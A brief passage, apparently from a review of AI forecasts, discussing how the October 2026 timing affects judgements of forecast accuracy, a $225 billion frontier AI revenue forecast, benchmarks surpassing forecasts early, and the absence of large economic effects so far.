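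The timing of the review makes forecasters look somewhat more cautious than they were. By October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but it could not yet have proved too high. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue by the end of 2026 may still turn out to be too high. The timing cannot explain the benchmark results, where AI passed some end-of-2026 forecasts a year early.

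Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point, and Todd found none.
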